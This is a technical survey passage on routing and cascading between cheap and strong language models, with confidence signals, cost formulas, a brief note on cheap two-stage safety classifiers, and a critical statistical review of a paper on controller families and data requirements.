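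Lugoloobi and colleagues also used these probes to build a router that chose among five options, three of which were GPT-OSS-20B at different reasoning settings. On a standard set of mathematics problems, it matched the best option's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On the harder AIME 2025 contest, which has only 30 problems, it saved 37%.

Commercial providers rarely expose activations, but a router can use activations from a different model than the one that answers the query. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) ran each query through an open model and trained a small network on its activations to predict which other models would answer correctly. Across 11 large models, the average AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.804 for the best router based on text embeddings. Running the open model added 0.76% to the cost of the answers. That share would be much larger if the cheaper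 model in the pair were very cheap, because the open model whose activations worked best had 122 billion parameters and could cost more to run than the cheaper model.

Activations kept part of their advantage over embeddings on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers left a very hard exam out of the training data and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.64 for activations and at most 0.55 for embeddings. But better predictions do not always make a router more accurate. In a pool of nine models of mixed size, the router based on activations beat the best single model by 1.2 points, and the best embedding router beat it by 1.1. The main benefit of activations there was lower cost, since they saved 29% relative to the most expensive model, compared with 16% for embeddings.

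### After the cheap model has answered

Once the cheaper model has answered, the controller can also use its token probabilities. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared these with two inputs available before the answer, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of those inputs, the question's embedding, required a simple classifier trained on 1,000 graded questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, while the other two inputs needed no training. The last two columns of the table give the average AUROC for predicting whether the small model is right.

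| Input | Available | Time needed | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query embedding | Before the answer | Under 1 ms | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | Before the answer | 0.5–0.8 s | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Average token log-probability | After the answer | 1.5–4.8 s | 0.681 | 0.782 |

The embedding classifier nearly matched token probabilities on the exam it had trained on, but was close to useless on trivia. Nguyen attributes this to the classifier having learned which kinds of exam questions were easy, whereas token probabilities reflect how the model handled each question. A classifier trained on more varied questions might transfer better.

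An AUROC of 0.68 is also a weak basis for routing. Deferring the least confident 20% of the MMLU-Pro questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3%, but deferring a random 20% would have raised it to about 44.4%. At a deferral rate of 60%, the lead over random deferral was 3.6 points. One likely reason for the small gains is that Sonnet also fails many of the questions on which the small models are least confident.

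The token probabilities of very small models may give no usable signal. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Average entropy was effectively zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, so in those cases it could not separate good answers from bad ones.

A cascade can also estimate how well the strong model would do, which brings its decisions closer to the best deferral rule. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) combines the small model's internal states with a prediction of the large model's confidence. On classification tasks with models from one family, this cut deferrals by up to 42.5% compared with using ordinary confidence.

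### One score from many token probabilities

A classifier gives one probability for its chosen label, but a language model gives one for each token it writes. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives the probability of the whole answer. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log P(answer) = log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n.

No term is above zero, so a longer answer almost always has a lower total. Dividing by n gives the average. Consider three answers:

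| Answer | Total log-probability | Average | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 2 tokens at 0.90 | −0.21 | −0.105 | 0.90 |
| Long: 40 tokens at 0.98 | −0.81 | −0.020 | 0.98 |
| Long with one doubtful token: 39 at 0.99, one at 0.30 | −1.60 | −0.040 | 0.30 |

A controller that uses the total would defer the second answer before the first, even though each token in the second is more certain. Using the average corrects that, but makes the third answer look safer than the first. If the third answer's doubtful token is the year of a treaty, the answer is quite likely wrong, but averaging that token with 39 easy ones hides the problem. The lowest token probability does single out the third answer, but it can also raise false alarms, because a model may split its probability between synonyms such as "big" and "large".

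Gupta and colleagues found both biases in translations by FLAN-T5, a family of small Google models. Routing by the total tended to defer long outputs, and routing by the average tended to defer short ones. Length was still somewhat informative, since the longest translations often repeated themselves and were worth deferring.

One solution was to train a controller on several such scores at once. It takes fixed quantiles of an answer's token probabilities, so the number of inputs is the same for an answer of any length. Quantile 0 is the lowest probability, and quantile 0.8 is the value that about 80% of the tokens fall below. A five-layer neural network combines the quantiles with the total and the average.

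For questions with a right answer, the training label is 1 if only the large model is right and 0 otherwise. Like the soft-blocking label in the previous section, this label ignores the queries that only the small model gets right. For translation, the network predicts the difference between the two models' quality scores.

The table shows how much each rule improved on random deferral, as a percentage of the random rule's average score over all deferral rates.

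| Task | Total | Average | Trained on quantiles | Trained with embeddings from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | −2.6 | −0.3 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| TriviaQA | −13.1 | 3.6 | 15.5 | 19.6 |
| Questions in Swahili | 9.7 | −5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 2.8 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

These percentages can make the gains look larger than they are. The FLAN-T5 models answered fewer than a tenth of the trivia questions correctly, so the 15.5% improvement there amounts to about 1.3 points of accuracy. Among rules that used only the small model's token probabilities, the trained controller was best or tied for best on 10 of 17 datasets, but the plain total beat it on six. The method in the last column requires running part of the large model, which customers of a commercial provider cannot do. The models are long obsolete, but the finding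 that no single way of condensing token probabilities worked best on every task has aged better.

### Self-checks and repeated samples

The cheap model can also check its own answer with another call. For example, in p(True), one of eight confidence signals that *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) compares, the model judges its answer "True" or "False", and the controller divides the probability of "True" by the sum of the two probabilities. The model writes only one token for this check but has to read the prompt and answer again. With the 1,800-token prompts and 80-token answers from the first section, the check would cost about 0.019 cents on Haiku 5.5, nearly as much as the 0.022 cents for the answer. The wording of the check may also affect the result, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests a second version that presents the task as an audit.

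Sampling several answers usually costs the most. The controller groups the k answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are:

disagreement = −Σ_c s_c · log s_c / log k,

where s_c is the share of answers in group c. The result is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they all differ. If seven of ten answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 20, it is 0.35.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals* reports an AUROC of 0.871 for this measure on school mathematics, with a strong model about 12 times the size of the cheap one. Deferring by disagreement was up to nine points more accurate than deferring the same share at random. But on synthetic arithmetic, a rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question did just as well without calling any model, so the paper recommends comparing every signal with a simple estimate of difficulty. Disagreement was also a usable signal for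 the very small models whose token entropy was near zero, but the resulting systems used more tokens than the small model alone in all 35 combinations.

### When a cheap answer stops paying for itself

Let d be the deferral rate, and let a and b again be the costs of a cheap and a strong call. A cascade costs a + d·b per query, and always using the strong model costs b. The cascade is therefore cheaper only when

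d < 1 − a / b.

If the controller needs k cheap answers before it decides, the limit becomes 1 − k·a / b. These are the highest deferral rates at which a cascade still saves money:

| Strong call costs | One cheap answer | Five answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a cheap call | 50% | never | never |
| 10 times | 90% | 50% | never |
| 40 times | 97.5% | 87.5% | 75% |

For the mathematics result above, if prices were proportional to model size, a cascade with ten samples would save money only at deferral rates below about 17%.

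A cascade costs more than a router with the same deferral rate because it also pays for the cheap answers it discards. If a cheap call costs a, a strong call costs b, and both systems defer a fraction d of queries, the router costs a + d·(b − a) per query on average and the cascade costs d·a more. To match the router's cost, the cascade has to multiply its deferral rate by 1 − a/b. When the router defers 35% of queries, the cascade can defer 31.5% if a strong call costs ten times as much as a cheap one, but only 17.5% if it costs twice as much.

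In return, a cascade's controller can evaluate an answer before deciding whether to defer. As an earlier example showed, this can be worth far more than the price of a cheap call, but only if the controller can distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Brick* (2026), which introduces a competing router, tested a FrugalGPT-style cascade over three models. The cascade scored 69.4%, while always using the strongest model scored 75.0%. Counting the rejected answers raised the cascade's cost from 0.28 to 0.41 cents per call. It sent only about 3% of queries to the strongest model, so a different threshold might have narrowed the gap in scores.

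### Combining a router with a cascade

The two arrangements can be combined by deciding, for each query, whether the cheap model is worth trying. Let g′ be the gain from deferring as estimated after the cheap answer arrives. Keeping that answer is better when g′ is below b, and it then saves b − g′ compared with calling the strong model. Trying the cheap model first is therefore worthwhile, compared with going straight to the strong one, when

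E[ max(0, b − g′) ] > a.

Suppose the cheap model has a 2% chance of answering a query correctly, the strong model has an 80% chance, and the controller can check answers perfectly. When the cheap model is right, keeping its answer avoids the strong call (0.10) and the strong model's 0.20 risk of error, saving 0.30. That happens only 2% of the time, so the expected saving is 0.006. The cheap call costs 0.01, so the controller should go straight to the strong model.

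Dekoninck and colleagues call the general method cascade routing. Before each call, the controller scores every set of models it might end up running (only the cheap one, only the strong one, or both) by the expected quality of the set's best answer minus λ times its total cost. It picks the highest-scoring set, runs the cheapest model in it that has not yet run, then updates its estimates and chooses again.

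In their example, the cheap model has an estimated quality of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, and the strong model has an estimated quality of 0.8 and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring uncertainty in the estimates, the cheap model alone scores 0.45, the strong model alone 0.70, and both together 0.65, so the controller calls the strong model first. With λ = 1, the scores are 0, −0.2 and −0.7, so it calls the cheap model first. The controller can also call the cheap model after a poor answer from the strong one, which an ordinary cascade cannot do.

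The table compares the methods by their quality in percent, averaged over a range of budgets. The ordinary cascade only compares the current answer's score with a threshold, while the improved one, also by Dekoninck and colleagues, takes into account how well later models are likely to do.

| Test | Router | Ordinary cascade | Improved cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, three models, low noise | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
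| RouterBench, three models, high noise | 71.8 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| SWE-Bench (software repair), ten models | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
| Mathematics and programming, Qwen 2.5 models | 58.2 | 47.0 | 52.6 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama models | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

The large gain on SWE-Bench came almost entirely from the improved cascade and relied on checking each repair with the benchmark's own tests, which an operator would not normally have. In the mathematics and programming test, the controller was given the benchmark each question came from. This made its quality estimates very good before any model had answered, and cascade routing did no better than a plain router. On tasks where the controller estimated quality from token probabilities, cascade routing gained at most about 1.2 points.

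With only one cheap and one strong model, deciding before the cheap call gains less, because skipping that call saves only its price, which is small when the strong model costs 40 times as much. A cascade is mainly worth building when the cheap model's answer gives the controller much more information than the query does, as when a program can run tests on the answer.

### Changing the cheap model

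An operator who can retrain the cheap model can improve the signal itself. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, reason that a small model should not spend its limited capacity on material that the cascade will defer anyway. Their simplest loss is

−Σ_i α_i · log p_cheap(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}),

where y_i is the i-th token of the reference answer. The factor α_i is 1 if the most likely token under either model is the right one, and 0 otherwise. The cheap model therefore doesn't train on tokens that both models get wrong. The strong model stays fixed.

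The experiments tested this with two of Google's PaLM 2 models, and the cascade deferred to the stronger one when the average log-probability was low. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the cascade gained about two points of accuracy for the same amount of computation. Across the experiments, much of the benefit came from better answers by the small model, not only from a more reliable confidence score.

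*Gatekeeper* (2025) fine-tunes the small model after ordinary training to raise its confidence when it is right and lower it when it is wrong. A parameter sets the trade-off between the small model's own usefulness and the quality of deferral. The resulting confidence score still does not account for the strong model's errors.

*AutoRelAnnotator* (2026), which judges whether search advertisements are relevant, takes a more conventional approach and fine-tunes every model in the cascade for accuracy before calibrating the deferral rule. The fine-tuned models reached 87–89% accuracy, while the paper gives 68–72% for existing cascades of general-purpose models on specialised tasks. For a narrow task, ordinary fine-tuning may help more than a better deferral signal.

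### Deferring part of an answer

A long answer may go wrong in only a few places. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, study two ways to defer less than the whole. In token-level deferral, the controller chooses which model writes each token, and the cheap model can continue from a token that the strong one supplied. In one-time deferral, the strong model takes over at position j and finishes the answer. The loss to be minimised is then

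loss from the first j − 1 tokens + cost of having the strong model finish from j.

Setting j = 1 defers the whole output, and setting it one past the last token defers nothing. Rayan and Tewari give consistent surrogate losses for both versions. On news summaries and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, both versions achieved better trade-offs between cost and accuracy than deferring whole outputs.

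The savings with commercial models depend on how the provider charges for text that the strong model reads. Suppose a prompt has 1,800 tokens and the answer has 400. At the prices in the first section, the whole answer would cost 1.52 cents from Opus 5.5. If Opus took over after the cheaper model had written 300 tokens, it would read 2,100 tokens and write 100, which would cost 1.04 cents, assuming the provider lets it continue another model's text. With token-level deferral, the operator would pay for the prompt again at every handover, so it makes more sense for models on the operator's own machines.

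*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a simpler way to avoid wasted work. The controller monitors the cheap model's token probabilities as it writes and can stop it mid-answer to call the strong model. Stopping early saves little money if the cheap model is very cheap, but it shortens the wait.

### Two-stage safety classifiers

Cascades also reduce the computation needed to screen conversations for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first such system increased computation by 23.7%. A better classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation together, needed 50% more computation. The current system, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes in detail, adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It runs a linear probe on Claude's activations throughout each reply and calls a more computationally intensive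 classifier only when the probe's score exceeds a threshold.

The first stage adds almost no computation because it uses activations that Claude already computes. In related tests by Anthropic, linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

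## Controller families and how much data each needs

A controller's performance depends on its inputs and on the kind of rule it can learn from them. Jiang and colleagues, whose broad definition of a controller appears in the first section, sort these rules into four families, from least to most flexible. They argue that the right family depends on how many graded queries the operator has, and that the most flexible one is sometimes a poor choice.

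### The four families

The least flexible family makes one fixed choice for all queries. With two models, the operator computes each model's average deferral loss on past queries and always uses the model with the lower loss. The software library in *LLMRouter* (2026) includes two even simpler rules, one that always picks the smallest model by parameter count and one that always picks the largest.

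A partition controller sorts queries into a few groups and makes one choice per group. Moslem and Kelleher summarise a common recipe as embed, cluster, rank and route:

1. Turn every training query into an embedding.
2. Run k-means, which places K centres among the embeddings, assigns each query to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its queries, and repeats until the groups settle.
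3. Within each group, compute both models' average loss and keep the better model.
4. Find the centre nearest to each new query and use the model kept for that group.

*Breaking the Tie* (2026) uses a router of this kind as a baseline. The groups can also come from labels. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026), a small language model classifies each prompt by type of task, and the label determines which model answers. A shallow decision tree forms groups with a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the cheap model's confidence is below 0.6. A tree three tests deep has at most eight groups. Training a tree uses the graded results to choose the splits, whereas k-means uses only the inputs.

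The groups are not always useful. The survey *Doing More with Less* (2025) describes a k-means router whose clusters did not generalize from training data to test data. The best model for a cluster was often the best model overall, so the router added little over always using that model.

A per-query controller computes a separate score for every query. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the query's features. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Neural networks can represent more intricate rules. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, tests one with several layers of 100 units, along with simpler methods. A nearest-neighbour controller (kNN) fits no parameters at all. It looks up the k most similar past queries and averages each model's loss on them:

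estimated loss of a model = (1/k) · (sum of its losses on the k nearest queries).

*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) gives an example in which the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 defers to a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers. The controller is a plug-in estimator built from two logistic regressions on both models' internal activations. On MMLU-Pro, it used 12–19% less computation than random deferral at the same error rate.

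Gated controllers are the most flexible family. They first check an outside signal that the learned part of the controller does not receive as input. If the signal is confident, a fixed rule acts on it. Otherwise, a controller from one of the other families decides. For example, an operator might defer every query that a separate detector flags as medical and use logistic regression to route the rest.

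Each family includes the less flexible ones as special cases. A partition with one group is a fixed choice, a per-query controller acts as a partition if it gives every query in a group the same score, and a gate that never activates leaves every decision to the controller behind it.

### Why a richer family can do worse

A richer family can't do worse than a simpler one given unlimited data, because it includes all of the simpler family's rules. But when data is limited, training a richer family means selecting from more rules using the same noisy results, which makes it more likely that the selected rule only looks good by chance.

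Kind B from the second section illustrates this. Only the strong model is right on 7 in 30 of these queries, and only the cheap model on 1 in 30. At a price of 0.09, deferring lowers the loss by 0.11 per query. A controller that learns from graded examples defers if the strong model's net lead exceeds 9% of the sample. It makes the wrong choice about 15% of the time with 10 examples, 9% with 30, and about 1% with 100.

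Suppose the controller has 100 examples of kind B. If it treats them as one group, it loses about 0.0015 per query on average through mistakes. If it splits them into ten groups that differ only by chance, the average loss is about 0.017. A fixed rule that always used the strong model would lose nothing on these queries. Splitting is worthwhile only if the groups really differ. If half of them had a gain of 0.40 and the other half a gain of zero, a perfect split would save 0.045 per query by avoiding useless strong calls.

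This also explains why a per-query controller does not always need much data. A kNN controller with k = 100 averages as many results as a cluster of 100 queries, but centres the group on the new query. Li argues that kNN needs fewer examples than methods that fit parameters, if similar queries suit similar models. In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) instead suggest replacing the embedding with a few yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a query needs several steps of reasoning. This simpler input can reduce overfitting.

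General learning theory describes the same trade-off. Rayan and Tewari bound the error from limited data using Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of rules can fit random labels. A richer family fits them more closely, so its bound is weaker for the same amount of data. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves a similar bound for deferral to several experts.

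Zeng and Jing (2025), in *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing*, find a related difference between single queries and groups. They want a guarantee that the controller rarely keeps a query when the cheap model's answer is too far from the strong model's. If this must hold for each query separately, whatever the distribution of queries, the controller must nearly always defer queries on which the answers are too far apart. Without further assumptions, it can't identify those queries from past results, so it would have to defer almost everything. A guarantee for each of several groups chosen in advance is feasible if every group has enough past queries.

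### A theory of when to use each family

The controllers that Jiang and colleagues study have four actions. They can use the cheap model's answer, have the cheap model gather context before it answers, defer to the strong model, or abstain. The paper calls gathering context "retrieval", but in the tests on images and logic the cheap model only describes the image or lists the key facts, without searching any documents. The loss of an action is

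1{wrong} + h + 0.05 · k.

Here h is the risk of the answer. On image questions it is 0 if the image supports the answer, 0.5 if nobody could verify it from the image, and 1 if the image contradicts it. The cost k is 1 for the cheap model, 2 for gathering context, 2.3 for deferring and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining counts as wrong but carries no risk. Scoring every action on every query gives a loss matrix, with one row per query and one column per action. The entries for image questions range between these extremes:

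| Action | Loss if right and supported | Loss if wrong and contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model answers | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Cheap model gathers context, then answers | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Defer to the strong model | 0.115 | 2.115 |
| Abstain | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The theory first limits what any controller can gain over the best fixed choice. Let R be the set of queries on which some other action has a lower loss. A controller can gain only on queries in R, so

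gain ≤ (share of queries in R) × (largest improvement on any one query).

This limit is useful when R is small. In the running example, the best fixed choice is the strong model, and the cheap model has a lower loss on 80 of the 100 queries. The largest improvement on a single query is 1.09, so the limit is 0.87. But the oracle router gains only 0.122, because on 75 of those 80 queries the cheap model saves only the 0.09 difference in price.

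A partition has an exact formula. If p_g is the share of queries in group g, and γ_g is how much the group's best action improves on the best fixed choice, then

gain of the partition = Σ_g p_g · γ_g.

When the groups are kinds A, B and C from the second section, all of the gain comes from C. The strong model is best for A and B, but using the cheap model for C lowers the loss by 0.15 on half of the queries, for an overall gain of 0.075.

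The controller must also learn each group's best action from data. A sufficient number of examples for group g is

n = (κ / (κ − 1)) · (16σ² + (8/3) · L_max · γ_g) · log(4M / δ) / (p_g · γ_g²),

unless the group is so rare that a separate minimum applies. In this formula κ is the number of cross-validation folds, σ² is a bound on how much an action's loss varies within a group, L_max is the largest possible loss, M is the number of actions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Small groups with small advantages need the most data. Meeting the condition guarantees only that the action learned for the group is no worse than the best fixed choice.

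For per-query controllers, Jiang and colleagues analyse a simpler rule. It scores every query, uses the cheap model's answer on most of them, and switches to a fallback for the lowest-scoring share q. Suppose the cheap model is wrong on a share μ of those low-scoring queries. Its average loss on them is μ · L_wrong + (1 − μ) · L_right, where L_wrong and L_right are its average losses on wrong and right answers. The fallback has an average loss of L_fallback, so switching helps if

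μ > m, where m = (L_fallback − L_right) / (L_wrong − L_right).

In a sample of n queries, about nq fall in this group. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the measured μ is within about √(2μ(1 − μ) log(2/δ) / (nq)) of the true value with probability 1 − δ. To get the sign of the gain right, this error has to be smaller than μ − m. Jiang and colleagues then replace μ with a, the score's AUROC for predicting whether the cheap model is right, and solve for n:

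n = 2a(1 − a) log(2/δ) / (qβ²), where β = a − m.

Here β is the margin above break-even, and the logarithm is natural. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. The paper also proves that any test for the simplified problem needs at least that many examples, up to a constant factor.

### The threshold on FOLIO

FOLIO is a set of logic questions that ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and 203 of them were available. For these questions h is 0.5 for every wrong answer, so the cheap model's loss is 0.05 when it is right and 1.55 when it is wrong. The fallback is abstaining, at a loss of 1. The break-even point is therefore

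m = (1 − 0.05) / (1.55 − 0.05) = 0.633.

The AUROC is 0.687, which gives β = 0.0528 before rounding. With q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05,

n = 2 × 0.687 × 0.313 × log 40 / (0.3 × 0.0528²) ≈ 1,900.

FOLIO has about a ninth of that, which by this theory is too few to tell whether a per-query controller would help, so a partition is the safer choice. For two sets of image questions, the same formula gives much lower thresholds: 23 examples for HallusionBench, which has 920, and 45 for A-OKVQA, which has 1,145.

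### The experiment

For the image and logic questions, the cheap model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, and the strong model was the 7-billion-parameter version. HallusionBench tests whether models misread or invent the contents of images, and A-OKVQA requires knowledge beyond the picture. On these two benchmarks, InternVL2.5-8B, from another model family, judged the risk of each answer.

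The fourth benchmark, SMS-Spam, has 1,114 text messages and uses no language models. The default action is a spam classifier with 99.1% accuracy, and deferring means using a generic classifier with 97.6% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues chose this weak fallback so that no controller could gain much. Another action beats the default on only 0.9% of the messages.

The experiment split each dataset into five folds, using four for training and the fifth for testing, and repeated this with five random seeds. The partition controllers used k-means with four, five, six or eight groups. The per-query controllers were boosted trees and logistic regression. The baselines were shallow decision trees and adaptations of the softmax and plug-in methods from the section on losses. The table gives the average loss of the best version of each method, with the standard deviation over seeds.

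| Controller | SMS-Spam | HallusionBench | A-OKVQA | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice | 0.0590 | 1.0000 | 0.4138 | 0.7520 |
| k-means partition | 0.0590 | 0.9093 ± 0.003 | 0.3902 ± 0.009 | 0.7195 ± 0.007 |
| Boosted trees or logistic regression | 0.0591 | 0.8970 ± 0.004 | 0.3805 ± 0.003 | 0.7546 ± 0.009 |
| Shallow-tree partition | – | 0.9104 ± 0.004 | 0.3742 ± 0.005 | 0.7981 ± 0.042 |
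| Softmax deferral | – | 0.9203 ± 0.005 | 0.3877 ± 0.004 | 0.7478 ± 0.008 |
| Plug-in deferral | – | 0.8990 ± 0.007 | 0.3756 ± 0.002 | 0.7705 ± 0.021 |

Among the first three rows, the method that the theory favours does best on each benchmark. The fixed choice does best on SMS-Spam, though by only 0.0001 in the rounded figures, and k-means reproduces that choice. The per-query controllers do best on both sets of image questions, and k-means does best on FOLIO.

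The other rows fit less well. On A-OKVQA, a tree partition has the lowest loss in the table. On FOLIO, the same kind of partition does worse than every other controller, while the softmax method, a per-query controller, does slightly better than the fixed choice. Jiang and colleagues attribute the tree's failure to having too few examples per group, sometimes as few as five. So a partition controller can still overfit much as a per-query controller does if, like this tree, it picks its groups using graded results.

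### A test of the outside signal

None of these four benchmarks has a separate signal, so the test of gated controllers used 5,000 questions from TextVQA, which is about text in photographs. For each question, a controller chose between a simple predictor based on the question and the type of image (8.4% accuracy) and a program that copies text it recognises in the photograph (15.4%). An answer earned partial credit if only some human annotators had given it. The gated controller copied text whenever the text recogniser was confident and otherwise left the decision to a learned controller.

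| Controller | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always copy recognised text | 0.8463 |
| Tree partition | 0.8445 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8595 |
| Gated controller | 0.8212 |

With 5,000 questions, the gated controller's advantage of 0.023 over the tree is unlikely to be sampling noise. However, only the gated controller had access to the text recogniser's output, so the test mainly shows the value of that information. It does not show that a gate uses the information better than a per-query controller would.

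In a test on A-OKVQA, a simple gate kept the cheaper model's answer if any of the answer's content words appeared in human-written explanations of the right answer. With k-means as the fallback, this gave a loss of 0.355. Per-query controllers that received features computed from the same explanations did worse, at 0.374 to 0.385. This is some evidence that a sensible hand-written rule can beat a learned one when there are only about a thousand examples. A deployed controller could not use this signal, because people wrote the explanations with the answers in view.

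### Problems with the threshold

The formula uses AUROC in place of the share of wrong answers among the low-scoring queries, but that share depends on how common errors are, and AUROC does not. On SMS-Spam, the AUROC is 0.991 and the break-even point for abstaining is 0.95, so the formula gives a positive margin and a threshold of about 130 examples. The dataset has 1,114 examples, so a per-query controller should be viable by the formula. But the lowest-scoring 30% of messages can contain at most 3% errors, far below the 95% needed. Jiang and colleagues notice this and override the formula on that benchmark.

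On FOLIO, the substitution may make the threshold too low. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, the lowest-scoring 30% of answers would be wrong about 66% of the time. That would shrink the margin to 0.03 and raise the threshold to about 6,000 examples.

The margin is also hard to measure. With 203 questions, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04, nearly as large as the margin. Moving the AUROC by one standard error changes the threshold to about 600 in one direction and about 24,000 in the other. Both exceed 203, but the range is too wide for an operator to plan how much data to collect.

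Even if correct, the threshold is only the number of examples needed to tell whether using a given score helps. It doesn't determine which controller to train, and learning a good score takes more data. A controller with fewer examples than the threshold won't necessarily do worse than a fixed choice. In the paper's simulation, which drew right and wrong outcomes directly instead of training a controller, the sign of the gain was correct 95% of the time with 43–69% of the examples that the formula requires.

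FOLIO does not meet the theory's condition for partitions either. The most valuable group in the paper's analysis contributes 0.047. With five folds, four actions and a largest loss of 1.615, the partition formula requires at least 660 examples even if losses within a group do not vary. Realistic variation would raise this into the thousands. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the theory can't be used to predict whether k-means should succeed with 203 questions when logistic regression fails.

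Jiang and colleagues computed the diagnostics after the fact, on the same held-out questions they used to compare the controllers. The agreement between theory and results is therefore a consistency check, and predicting which controller would win on a new dataset would be a harder test.

### How solid is the FOLIO result?

The case for preferring a partition when data are scarce depends mostly on k-means beating the fixed choice by 0.033 on FOLIO. The standard deviation of 0.007 comes from five splits of the same 203 questions, so it does not measure how much the result would change with new questions. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), on when tool-using agents should hold back, makes the same distinction for its own controller. The gain over the best fixed action was 0.0092 across 120 splits, but the confidence interval included zero once the analysis accounted for the limited number of task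 families.

A rough calculation suggests a similar problem here. Suppose the k-means controller abstained on a fifth of the 203 questions and used the cheap model for the rest. Abstaining saves 0.55 when the cheap model is wrong and loses 0.95 when it is right. The standard error of the overall gain would then be about 0.02, so a gain of 0.033 could plausibly be due to chance.

Automatic selection is more worrying. Jiang and colleagues also used cross-validation on the training folds to choose a controller from all the families, as an operator would have to do. On FOLIO, the chosen controllers were only 0.003 better than always using the cheap model. Cross-validation picked k-means in 19 of 25 runs, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the 4 runs in which it picked a per-query controller. But that controller's average loss is only 0.035 higher than that of k-means, so if those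 runs were typical, they explain about 0.006 of the 0.030 shortfall.

A more likely explanation is that the table appears to report the version of each controller with the lowest test loss. For k-means on FOLIO, that version had six groups. An operator has to choose the number of groups before seeing the test results, and cross-validation's choices varied across all four options. The paper also proves a limit on how much higher the loss from automatic selection can be than the best family's. On FOLIO, this limit is about 1.5 and the largest possible loss is 1.6, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

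In the paper's favour, k-means still won on FOLIO under seven sets of loss weights. But these comparisons reuse the same questions, so they do not reduce the sampling error.

### Deferral played a small part

Always deferring was not the best fixed choice on any of the four benchmarks. On HallusionBench, the best was always abstaining, with an average loss of 1.000, compared with 1.085 for the cheap model and 1.104 for the strong one. The strong model was 3.7 percentage points more accurate, but calling it added 0.065 to the loss. Jiang and colleagues examined a partition with four groups, which used the cheap model for 27% of the questions and abstained on the rest. It never deferred, but its average loss was still 0.048 lower than that of always abstaining.

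On FOLIO the larger model was 1.5 points less accurate than the smaller one, so the threshold of 1,900 examples applies to abstaining. If the fallback is deferral instead, its average loss is about 0.84, the break-even point falls to 0.53 and the margin rises to 0.16. The same formula then gives about 205 examples, almost exactly the number available. This figure is too optimistic because it assumes the larger model does as well on the low-scoring questions as on the others. Even so, it shows that whether FOLIO has enough examples depends on whether the fallback is abstaining or deferring.

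The controller's inputs also make these results hard to apply to routers and cascades. They include the strong model's confidence and whether its answer agrees with the cheap model's, so both models must run before the controller chooses an answer. The loss, however, includes only the cost of the action the controller selects. A router would have less information, and a controller that used these inputs in practice would save little or no money.

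### What more data buys

Other experiments compare the families on larger and smaller datasets, although they use pools of models rather than a single pair. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) trained routers on at most a few hundred questions per benchmark. A fixed choice of model for each benchmark averaged 69.9% accuracy. The k-means, kNN, logistic and small neural routers all scored between 69.3% and 70.0%, so none clearly beat the fixed choice.

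A fine-tuned text encoder, one of the most flexible controllers in the test, scored highest, at 71.9%. Its earlier training on text had presumably taught it useful features, so its parameter count probably overstates how much routing data it needs. However, after correcting for having picked the best of eleven rules, including the fixed ones, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the best rule did no better than a fixed choice.

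In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find modest improvements with much more data. They trained eight kinds of router to choose among nine models, first with a fixed text encoder and then with a fine-tuned one. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | 23,000 training queries | 302,000 training queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 68.14 | 68.61 |
| Fine-tuned | 68.56 | 69.33 |

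Fine-tuning adds 0.42 points with the smaller training set and 0.72 with the larger one. As expected from the theory, the more flexible routers benefit more from extra data. But thirteen times as much data added at most 0.8 points, and a kNN router with the larger training set and a larger encoder did as well as the fine-tuned routers did on average.

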